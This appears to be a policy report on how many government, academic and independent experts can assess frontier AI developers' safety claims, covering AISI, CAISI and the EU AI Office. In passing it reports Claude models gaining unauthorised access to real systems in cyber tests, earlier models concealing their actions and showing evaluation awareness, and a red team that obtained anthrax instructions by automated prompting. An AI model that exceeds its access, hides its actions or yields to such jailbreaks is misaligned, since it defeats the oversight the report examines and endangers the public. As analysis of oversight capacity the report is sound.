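# Who Can Assess Frontier AI Developers? Technical and Historical Expertise in Government and Academia

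## What must someone know to assess a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. Their models write software, work through scientific problems and operate computers with little supervision, and some of the same abilities could help a criminal break into a network or a terrorist make a biological weapon. Governments increasingly have to decide whether such a model is safe to release, whether the developer's safeguards work, and whether the company has kept its commitments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing centre in the US Commerce Department (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office employ people for this work.

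Most public knowledge of a new model comes from the company that made it. With each release, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though outside testers, including AISI, contributed some of the results. Anthropic also publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines the capabilities it regards as potentially catastrophic and how it will respond to them. Its periodic Risk Reports cover all its models together.

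### What the developer knows and the government does not

A government that works only from these documents knows less than the firm it is judging, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Some facts also reach outsiders late. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Three weeks earlier, in the Opus 5 card, the company had used Mythos 5 as the reference point for its most advanced AI research ability. A public reader of that card could not have asked how Opus 5 compared with the unreleased model, because few people knew it existed.

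Developers keep other facts private. Anthropic's case that Opus 5 falls below the company's danger threshold for automated AI research relies partly on internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's own work. Anthropic publishes little of this evidence "for competitive reasons". In the public version of its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) blacked out passages that might aid misuse or expose commercial information. The company's technical staff and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could read the full text.

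Regulators sometimes cannot check for themselves whether a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the developer must then notify the Commission. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on technical talent in AI governance, pointed out that nobody had a method for verifying from outside whether a company was training a large model. The rule therefore depends on companies to report themselves. They argue that regulators who do not understand how developers work will struggle to detect violations, and that firms comply better when they think a regulator could catch them.

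Part of this gap is due to a lack of access, since even an expert cannot check a redacted page. But officials need expertise to know what access to request.

### Technical expertise

Technical expertise is working knowledge of how developers train, test and secure frontier models, enough to check a developer's claims. It has several parts, usually held by different people.

An assessor must first understand how models are trained. A developer trains a model on an enormous amount of data, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant. The company saves snapshots during this process and keeps variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A score in a system card can come from any of these. Anthropic ran its AI-research tests of Opus 5 on an earlier snapshot, which it judged representative of the final model. Someone who has trained models would want to know what supported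 that judgement, but other readers will probably overlook the note.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and evaluations mislead in ways that take practice to spot. Some saturate, which means that models reach the top of the scale and the scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated AI-research tasks, and the company no longer relies on the suite, so it needs other evidence. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

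The choice of measure can matter just as much. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and awards up to 16 "flags" for progress. With software prompting the models to keep trying, the average rose from 5.56 flags for Claude Opus 4.8 to 10.14 for Opus 5, not quite double. Complete exploits, counted across prompted and unprompted attempts, rose from 2 to 99. A reader who looked only at the average would have missed most of the change. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that no evaluation existed for many other risks.

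Security covers two problems. A thief might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without safeguards, or the model might reach systems outside its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. The models could reach the internet because an environment at a third party was misconfigured. An assessor needs experience building such environments to judge whether the misconfiguration was due to poor practice or just bad luck.

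Finally, an assessor must know the domains in which the harm would occur, chiefly cyberattack, biology and loss of control. Knowledge of AI alone is of limited use in biology. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on Anthropic's automated biology tests, yet the company concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker of the two for developing novel weapons. In support, it described an experiment in which a model had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30 in its single run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another. Three runs is thin evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the exercise at scale. A biologist who has run design projects is better placed than a machine-learning engineer to judge whether that evidence is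 enough.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot correct. Developers call the underlying fault misalignment, and most of the evidence about it is indirect. The case on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) consists of eight linked claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. An assessor has to test each claim, including those about what the company would have noticed. Hardly anyone knows all of these fields well, so in practice assessment requires a team.

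### Historical expertise

Historical expertise is knowledge of what developers have promised, done and changed over time. It includes knowing what incidents the companies have had, who owns and controls them, and which staff have left and why. It also includes knowing how governments handled earlier technologies.

Developers change their commitments, and a claim that a model falls "below the threshold" means something different once the threshold has changed. Anthropic's August report listed changes since the previous edition to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to its rules on redaction and review. Incidents also change the meaning of older documents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary for security readers, drew attention to a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous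 requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and its disclosure changed the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A few weeks earlier, the Opus 5 card had listed real-time classifiers first among Anthropic's protections against that risk. Someone who keeps a file on the company would check which past assurances had depended on the faulty classifier.

Assessors also need to know precedents from other industries. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes. The software was wrongly classified as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. An official who knows that case will be more alert when a developer proposes the risk category for its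 own product.

### From "very low" to "low"

A change in Anthropic's documents shows how the two kinds of knowledge work together. The Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026 rated the risk from misalignment "very low". Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated it "low". The higher rating may not mean that the newer model is more dangerous, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, reported that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour.

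A technical reader would start with the basis for the ratings. In July, Anthropic carried over an earlier rating because it reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, and that its behaviour was no more worrying. The reader would need to judge whether the capability comparison is sound, and how much weight to give the audit when, as Anthropic noted, Opus 5 often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. Anthropic thought this evaluation awareness unlikely to have undermined its conclusions. It also reported that attempts to get around restrictions turned up in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but this figure means little without the total number of completions and the share of attempts that the monitoring misses.

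Someone reading as a historian would put the documents in order to find out when the rating changed. The series begins with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and continues with Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, three weeks older than the Opus 5.5 card, explains the change.

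| Date | Document | Rating of misalignment risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Pilot report, Bowman and colleagues | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 risk report, Anthropic | Very low but not negligible |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 card, Anthropic | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Risk Report, Anthropic | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic | Low rather than very low |
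| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic | Low, unchanged |

So the change came before Opus 5.5 and had little to do with it. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how its models had behaved in cyber tests. The first of these came six days after the Opus 5 card. The historical reader would also remember that Anthropic had kept the "very low" rating in an earlier 2026 risk report, even though that report recorded rare cases in which previous versions of a model had actively concealed what they were doing.

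The same reader would ask what follows from a worse rating. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A rating of "low" is probably far from what would have triggered that pledge. But an official who remembers the pledge and missed the rewrite would be wrong about what the company has committed to do if the rating worsens again.

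Some questions require both technical and historical expertise. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August while the company was gathering material to share with METR. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated the model's risk "very low" in February. Judging how much that matters requires understanding why such searches miss things and knowing which reports relied on the company's monitoring. Comparing the company's risk ratings also requires both kinds of expertise, because the wording changed. In July Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes", and in September the risk of "catastrophic harm". If the second phrase is narrower, the step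 up from "very low" may be larger than it looks.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it did not have to. His view depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which nobody can check from the published text.

### Does policy already defer too much to technologists?

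Mittelsteadt (2023) sees nearly the opposite problem in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. A computer scientist and research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, he argues that officials hand AI policy to technologists and leave out economists, lawyers and people who know the sectors that AI will affect. He counted 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee as technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. His strongest example is a task force on shared computing resources for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the underlying question, whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out, was one for economists. Two paragraphs of the task force's 104-page report addressed that question.

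This is a fair criticism of how governments choose who writes policy, but a much weaker argument against hiring people to check a developer's results. An economist can tell a minister whether a licensing scheme would protect the largest firms, but not whether a reassuring score came from a saturated test. Mittelsteadt and those who want more technical staff in government disagree mostly about who should lead. He accepts that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity, and cites a survey in which 87% of government leaders reported significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources. Reuel and colleagues, who want more technical staff, reject purely technical solutions and also ask for legal, political and social knowledge.

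Mittelsteadt's examples of deference also mix independent specialists with company executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose proposal to license powerful models soon gained sponsors in the Pennsylvania legislature. Legislators who rely on Altman because they have nobody of their own to ask have too little in-house technical expertise. The critique does apply to any plan to hire only engineers. An excellent engineer who read only the two Opus cards could easily have blamed the new model for a change that began with the company's incidents.

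### Who counts as an assessor

An assessor is a person who can judge a frontier developer's claims independently, whoever employs them. Given a new system card, an assessor should be able to identify an important claim that might be wrong, say what evidence would settle it, and either obtain that evidence or direct someone who can. They should also be able to report an unwelcome answer without the developer being able to threaten their job or pay. This test is more useful than going by job title or employer, since an institute also employs managers, recruiters and press officers.

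People qualify as assessors on technical grounds if they have trained, evaluated, attacked or secured large models, or if they know one of the risk domains well enough to design a test in it or find flaws in one. They qualify on historical grounds if they can reconstruct what the developer previously promised and reported, and show how the new claim differs. Either kind of expertise is enough for a person to be counted, as long as the count records which kind they have, because a government with ten experts of one kind and none of the other still has a gap.

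The Anthropic employees who reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report had the knowledge and the full text, but they fail because they were not independent. METR's reviewers pass. A ministerial adviser who has taken a course in machine learning fails on knowledge. A former employee who still holds shares in the developer has the knowledge, but their independence is doubtful. The hardest case is a professor of machine learning who has never worked with a model near the frontier. The professor could probably learn the job in some months but could not do it now. Such people should be counted separately, as potential assessors. Published staff figures seldom show who would pass, so an institute's technical headcount is only an upper limit on the number of technical assessors it employs.

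## How many people in government can assess frontier AI?

The main testing bodies of the British, American and European governments probably employ between 65 and 185 people who could independently judge a frontier developer's technical claims. That range is not based on an official count. AISI and the European Commission publish staff figures, but they define staff differently, and CAISI has published no headcount. The rest is inferred from budgets and press reports, plus a guess about how many technical employees could judge such claims.

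### AISI's technical staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the clearest figure. In June 2026, it reported "100+ technical staff" on its About page and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without numbers. In November, it still reported "over 100 technical staff" on its home page and added that it was "scaling quickly". These statements are consistent with either no growth or quite a lot, because "over 100" is only a minimum.

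In May 2026, the New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had "roughly 100 employees". The newspaper was probably counting only technical staff, or rounding, because a total of 100 would leave almost nobody in policy or operations. AISI's own wording is a better guide because it specifies which staff it covers, and it implies a total somewhat above 100.

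Some of these people clearly qualify as assessors. The New York Times described four of them tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused their direct requests, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

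Other technical staff at AISI research how to control models that are somewhat misaligned, study how AI influences people's views, or work on Inspect, a software tool that AISI publishes for running evaluations. A psychologist who runs persuasion experiments could judge a developer's claims about persuasion, but probably not its claims about cyberattacks. An engineer who maintains the testing software may never have to judge a developer's claims.

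It is also unclear how much of their expertise AISI's staff can use. AISI claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

### CAISI's size and budget

CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, is much smaller than AISI. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), called it "tiny". The best clue to its size comes from the AI news site Transformer, whose *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's but gave neither number. CAISI would have had at most 33 people if AISI employed 100 in total, and fewer than 50 if AISI employed 150, with a third of them in policy, operations and strategy.

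Published comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets disagree because they treat a loan differently. The Associated Press put AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. The AP counted only the appropriation, while Transformer included half of the loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

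AISI has £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. CAISI's appropriation alone is between an eighth and a ninth of that, and adding half the loan brings it to a little over a sixth. Transformer's ratio is the right one for judging what CAISI can spend this year, but the AP's is more useful for judging how many lasting jobs it can offer, since the loan covers only two years.

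Both ratios may already be out of date. HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the autumn Budget included an additional £120 million for AISI, but did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's budget to £106 million a year, around 14 times CAISI's appropriation. The AP was still using the one-eighth figure on 30 November, in a story that WSOC-TV carried as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The New York Times compared CAISI's $10 million for the year with £360 million for AISI, which must cover several years because AISI would need more than five to spend it at its current rate.

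Not everyone at CAISI tests models. A March 2026 presentation by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also covered guidelines, partnership agreements and tracking competition with China, all of which need staff (NIST, 2026). The presentation described evaluations of general ability, of dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and of Chinese models. CAISI had also built an imitation of Google's office software, with thousands of realistic files, and used it to study whether attackers could hijack an AI agent. CAISI's testers may be unusually good. Transformer reported that many people regard them as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI.

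### The European AI Office

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, the MEP Piotr Müller asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU could enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The other 100 or so work on other things, so counting all 140 as potential assessors would make the EU's capacity look more than three times as large as it is.

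Press figures for the unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. Taken literally, this means 38 new people on top of the 140, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's figure of 36 for the entire unit in the same week. The AP was probably describing the existing team as it took up its new powers. If so, the three figures describe roughly the same group, and vacancies, staff on loan or the date of the count could explain the differences.

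Virkkunen also told Müller that the majority had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". It isn't clear whether she meant a majority of the 40 or of the 140. Cybersecurity is only one of the fields an assessment team needs. She was answering a question about whether her staff could do the job, so she had some reason to describe them generously.

### The NSA, the laboratories and other countries

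The largest gap in the count is probably in the American national security agencies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, an organisation that places specialists in federal offices, describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as having one of the government's largest pools of cyber talent. Under a 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agency's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and advises on running commercial models safely on highly classified systems. Horizon gave no headcount for the centre.

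The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are another possible source of assessors. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A chemist there who can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent can assess that risk even if she has never trained a model. Horizon says the laboratories have a large scientific workforce and some experience of evaluations, but does not say how many people there have tested AI models.

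Some of these specialists already work with CAISI. NIST lists the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security as members of TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI leads. Adding up the people who work on each agency's evaluations could therefore count some experts twice.

Britain is also adding expertise outside AISI. Its 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which gave no staffing figure. The New York Times listed institutes similar to AISI in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but gave no headcounts. South Korea also has one.

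| Body | Figure | Date | Source | Who is in the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Over 100 | June and November 2026 | AI Security Institute | Technical staff only |
| AISI | Roughly 100 | May 2026 | The New York Times | "Employees", probably the technical staff |
| CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's staff | July 2026 | Transformer | All staff, with no base number |
| AI Office | Over 140 | Between April and August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández | All staff |
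| AI Office, safety unit | Over 40 | Between April and August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández | Everyone in the unit |
| AI Office, evaluation unit | 36 | 28 July 2026 | Stan | Everyone in the unit |
| AI Office, monitoring team | 38 | 31 July 2026 | Associated Press | "Additional" people, probably the same unit |
| NSA AI Security Center | None given | Mid-2026 | Horizon | Role described only |
| US national laboratories | None given for AI testers | Mid-2026 | Horizon | Role described only |
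| Institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore | None given | May 2026 | The New York Times | Countries named only |

### How to count assessors, and how the counts go wrong

Official statements are the best place to start, because an employer knows who works for it. But officials choose how to define "technical", and both AISI and the Commission had reason to define it generously. AISI gave its November figure in an appeal to job applicants, and the Commission gave its figure in answer to a politician who asked whether its staff could cope.

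Counting the names on staff pages avoids that problem, but these pages often list only the leadership and go out of date. In June, AISI's About page listed Adam Beaumont as interim director and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. In September, the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new post in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November, AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. A copy of the June page would by then have been wrong about both jobs. Outdated information matters more at a small centre. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials, who would be 6% to 15% of a staff of 20 to 50.

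Job titles are easy to collect but can misrepresent people's expertise. President Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior AI policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists whose expertise, the Associated Press noted, was in technology investment. A count by title would probably have included both as government AI experts. Leung's title at AISI was technical, but she had previously led the governance team at OpenAI. She may well qualify on both technical and historical grounds, but her title alone doesn't show that. Titles also don't show how much time someone works for the government, which matters when professors keep their university posts.

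Where no headcount exists, as with CAISI, estimating staff numbers from the budget can be badly misleading. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year below the senior leadership. Dividing its £66 million budget by that salary gives 455 people, more than four times the 100 technical staff it reports, because the budget also covers other teams, pensions and research costs. At AISI's overall spending per technical employee, about $880,000, CAISI's $10–15 million would support between 11 and 17 technical staff. If CAISI spent everything on people at an assumed $250,000 each, it could employ between 40 and 60. The estimates therefore range from 11 to 60, which is only precise enough to rule out extremes.

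Another option is to count results. Transformer reported that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. This is decent evidence that AISI does more, or at least that developers credit it more, but weak evidence of how many assessors CAISI has, because CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to share results confidentially, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

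### Counting years instead of people

In its first progress report, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the forerunner of AISI, measured its expertise by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of experience between them, about a 17-fold increase.

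The department reported a headcount of 14 Taskforce researchers from the same period in an undated parliamentary answer, which Parallel Parliament published as *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. If both figures describe the same team, its members averaged about three and a half years of frontier experience, only slightly more than Rajkumar had. So most of the 17-fold rise came from hiring more people, and very little from hiring more experienced ones.

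Total experience reflects losses that headcount misses. If an institute replaces a researcher who has ten years at the frontier with a graduate who has one, its headcount stays the same but its total experience falls by nine years. Total experience also shows when a large department has little experience of frontier AI. In June 2023, a minister with 1,500 civil servants had only one person who could speak about frontier models from experience.

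Adding up years of experience also has serious faults. The Taskforce did not define "the frontier of AI", and it was recruiting from companies, nonprofits and universities whose staff had very different access to the largest models. A team of 14 gains 14 years of experience annually if nobody leaves, even if its members learn little. Three years of work on the models of 2020 would be less useful now than one year on those of 2025. Two people with 25 years each would equal the whole 2023 team on this measure, yet they could not cover cyberattack, biology and loss of control between them. The measure also leaves out a biologist who knows how people make pathogens but has never worked on AI. It would be most useful next to a headcount, with the years split by field and limited to recent work.

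### Who keeps track of what developers have promised?

None of the official figures above measures historical expertise. AISI counts technical staff, and the Commission counts everyone in a unit and describes their backgrounds as mostly technical. The 2023 measure counted years of AI research, so a decade spent studying how AI companies keep or change their commitments would have added nothing to it.

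Technical headcounts leave out staff who probably have some of this knowledge. AISI recruits its policy, operations and strategy teams from Downing Street, the national security community, startups and large companies. These people know how governments make decisions, and some of them must deal with developers regularly. It is unclear whether any of them keeps a systematic record of developers' promises, incidents and policy changes, and a headcount would not show this.

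American intelligence agencies have a similar job for foreign companies. Under a 2026 presidential memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of information on foreign AI, including rivals' models and policies. Horizon's overview mentions no office with the same task for American developers, though theirs are the models the US government most often has to judge.

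These institutions are also young. The Taskforce began in June 2023, so by the end of 2026 nobody could have followed developers from inside AISI or its forerunner for more than about three and a half years. Employees who came from a developer may know that company's history much better. But there is no sound basis for estimating the number of historical assessors in government, so the estimate below leaves them out.

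### An estimate for three governments

The estimate multiplies the number of staff at each body by the share in technical jobs, and then by the share of those who could judge a developer's claim in at least one field. The low figure uses the lowest value at every step, and the high figure uses the highest.

| Body | Staff | Share in technical jobs | Share of those who could assess | Technical assessors |
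| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | 100–130 technical staff | Already counted | 50–90% | 50–117 |
| CAISI | 20–50 in total | 60–80% | 50–90% | 6–36 |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36–45 in total | 51–80% | 50–90% | 9–32 |
| Total | | | | About 65–185 |

The upper limit of 130 for AISI allows for some growth since it began advertising "over 100" staff. If it had many more than 130, it would probably advertise a bigger number. CAISI's range comes from Transformer's ratio. The upper end assumes that AISI has 150 staff in total, three times as many as CAISI. The lower end assumes that AISI has 100, five times as many, since "more than three times" would be an odd way to describe a wider gap. CAISI's technical share is a guess that leaves room for the people who write guidelines and manage agreements. For the EU, the minimum of 51% comes from Virkkunen's "majority", assuming she meant the safety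 unit, and the 80% is another guess.

The last share, the 50% to 90% of technical staff who could assess a developer's work, has the least evidence behind it. At 50%, half of the staff would not qualify because they build tools, do research that never involves checking a developer's work, or are still learning. At 90%, nearly all of them would qualify. No one has publicly tested these employees on a real system card.

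Taking the midpoint of every assumption gives about 115 assessors. Varying only the share who could assess frontier AI gives totals from roughly 83 to 149, while varying all the staff numbers and technical shares together gives totals from roughly 91 to 144. So more than half of the uncertainty would remain even if the headcounts were exact.

The total leaves out the NSA, the national laboratories, other intelligence and cyber agencies, the rest of the AI Office and the institutes of other countries. If, purely for illustration, the eight other national institutes averaged ten assessors each and the NSA and the laboratories had 100 between them, the top of the range would rise from 185 to 365. The laboratories alone could have more than 100 if the count included every weapons scientist who can judge a model's answer to a chemistry question, though most of them could not design the test that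 produced the answer.

Far fewer people can assess any single question. AISI lists seven research areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards, control and human influence. Its midpoint estimate of about 80 assessors would give each area 11 or 12 if they were spread evenly. Around a dozen people at AISI, the best-staffed of the three institutes, may therefore be able to judge a claim about, for example, whether a model would evade monitoring, and perhaps two or three at CAISI.

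AISI accounts for about 70% of the midpoint total, so other governments depend heavily on one institute in London. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. Demand for its staff is growing. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also offered developers independent evaluations of their models, but neither offer came with a new headcount.

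## How many people in universities and independent bodies can?

Governments can also rely on assessors they do not employ. METR has read Anthropic's unredacted reports, Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and universities train many of the people governments and developers later hire. Perhaps 115 to 325 people in universities and independent bodies could check a frontier developer's technical claims today, compared with an estimated 65 to 185 in the three main government testing bodies. The first estimate is rougher because there is no agreement on who belongs to the field. Far fewer people track what developers promise and do, and there may be fewer than ten full-time posts for that work.

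### Who belongs to the field?

The most detailed count, from September 2025, was about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and almost 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It was made by estimating each AI safety organisation's staff from its website, so it treats people as part of the field if they work at an organisation known for AI safety. A rougher estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100 respectively.

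That total includes employees of the developers and of governments. Excluding them leaves about 480 technical people and 380 others. These figures still contain obvious errors. The count includes one research group twice. It lists 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a staff member put the number of technical people at about 18. It also omits researchers who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments.

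The count also includes support staff. It lists 40 people at GovAI, a policy institute based in London. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also gives 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, but only 17 of them were on the research team. The others included recruiters, office managers and executive assistants.

The field looks much larger when counted by papers instead of employers, so that it includes anyone who wrote an AI safety paper, wherever they work. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, by title and abstract, and classed 2,328 as AI safety. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not yet including the 2026 NeurIPS papers. Most of the 2026 safety papers had no detectable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

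Few of these authors do an assessor's work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the papers, and training models to behave well accounts for another 457. Only 55 are about measuring dangerous capabilities, 9 about controlling models that may be misaligned, and 3 about biological risk. These numbers understate the available expertise, because biologists publish elsewhere and much testing work never goes to a conference. Even so, a government recruiting from people who publish safety papers would probably find many who can examine a model's internals and very few who have tested whether a model could help make a pathogen.

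Researchers' own labels are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of expertise, because anyone can add one. On Google Scholar, 45 people described their field as AI governance in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025.

### An estimate of the outside pool

The estimate below is based on the September 2025 staff figures and a guess about how many people in each group could judge a developer's technical claim without further training.

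| Group | People | Share who could assess | Technical assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluators and model testers | About 100 | 50–90% | 50–90 |
| University safety groups | 130–260 | 15–40% | 20–104 |
| Other technical nonprofits and companies | About 240 | 10–30% | 24–72 |
| Policy institutes and advocacy groups | About 380 | 5–15% | 19–57 |
| Total | | | About 115–325 |

METR, with 31 people, and Apollo, with 19, make up half of the first group. The rest work at smaller organisations that attack or examine models, such as FAR and Transluce. The estimate uses the same share for this group as for government technical staff because their work is similar. The university range starts from the number of people listed and doubles it, because the only group whose own figure is available is nearly twice its listed size. The third group's share is lower because it includes fellowship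 organisers and interpretability start-ups. Policy institutes also have some technical people. For example, GovAI's threat modelling team has worked out how a test result about biology might translate into a yearly risk of an epidemic.

The university row contributes most to the uncertainty. It ranges from 20 to 104 assessors, mainly because no survey has measured how many academics have worked with models near the frontier. The staff figures are also more than a year old. Technical safety staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and if that growth continued, the technical rows would now be about a quarter higher.

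### Where new AI PhDs go

Most of the AI researchers universities train go to work for companies, though the share has fallen in the last few years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024: 62.75% took jobs in industry, 31.59% in academia and 1.96% in government. The report also gives industry's share as 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Those two figures appear to leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

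Companies' share of new AI PhDs fell between 2022 and 2024 because universities and government hired more of them. Company hires rose slightly, from 280 to 288, while academic hires rose from 79 to 145 and government hires from 3 to 9. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

Figures on new graduates' first jobs don't fully show how many experts stay in universities. An academic job may be a short postdoctoral post, after which the researcher can still leave for a company. The figures also leave out professors who resign, and those who keep their university post while working part of the week for a developer. Losing an established professor probably does more damage than losing a graduate, because the professor would have trained others.

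Stanford's figures come from the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American departments of computer science, computer engineering and information. The newest degree figures in *Taulbee Survey 2025* are for 2024–25. Its chapter on *Doctoral Programs* puts industry's share of new American computing PhDs with known jobs at 61.4%, compared with 60.4% in 2020. AI graduates therefore now choose industry at about the same rate as computing graduates in general. The trend covers only the 63 departments that reported every year. The survey's average response rate among American institutions was 73%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

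The supply of experts may soon shrink. In the same 63 departments, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. Since a doctorate takes about five years, governments and universities would notice the shortfall around the end of the decade.

### What outsiders cannot check

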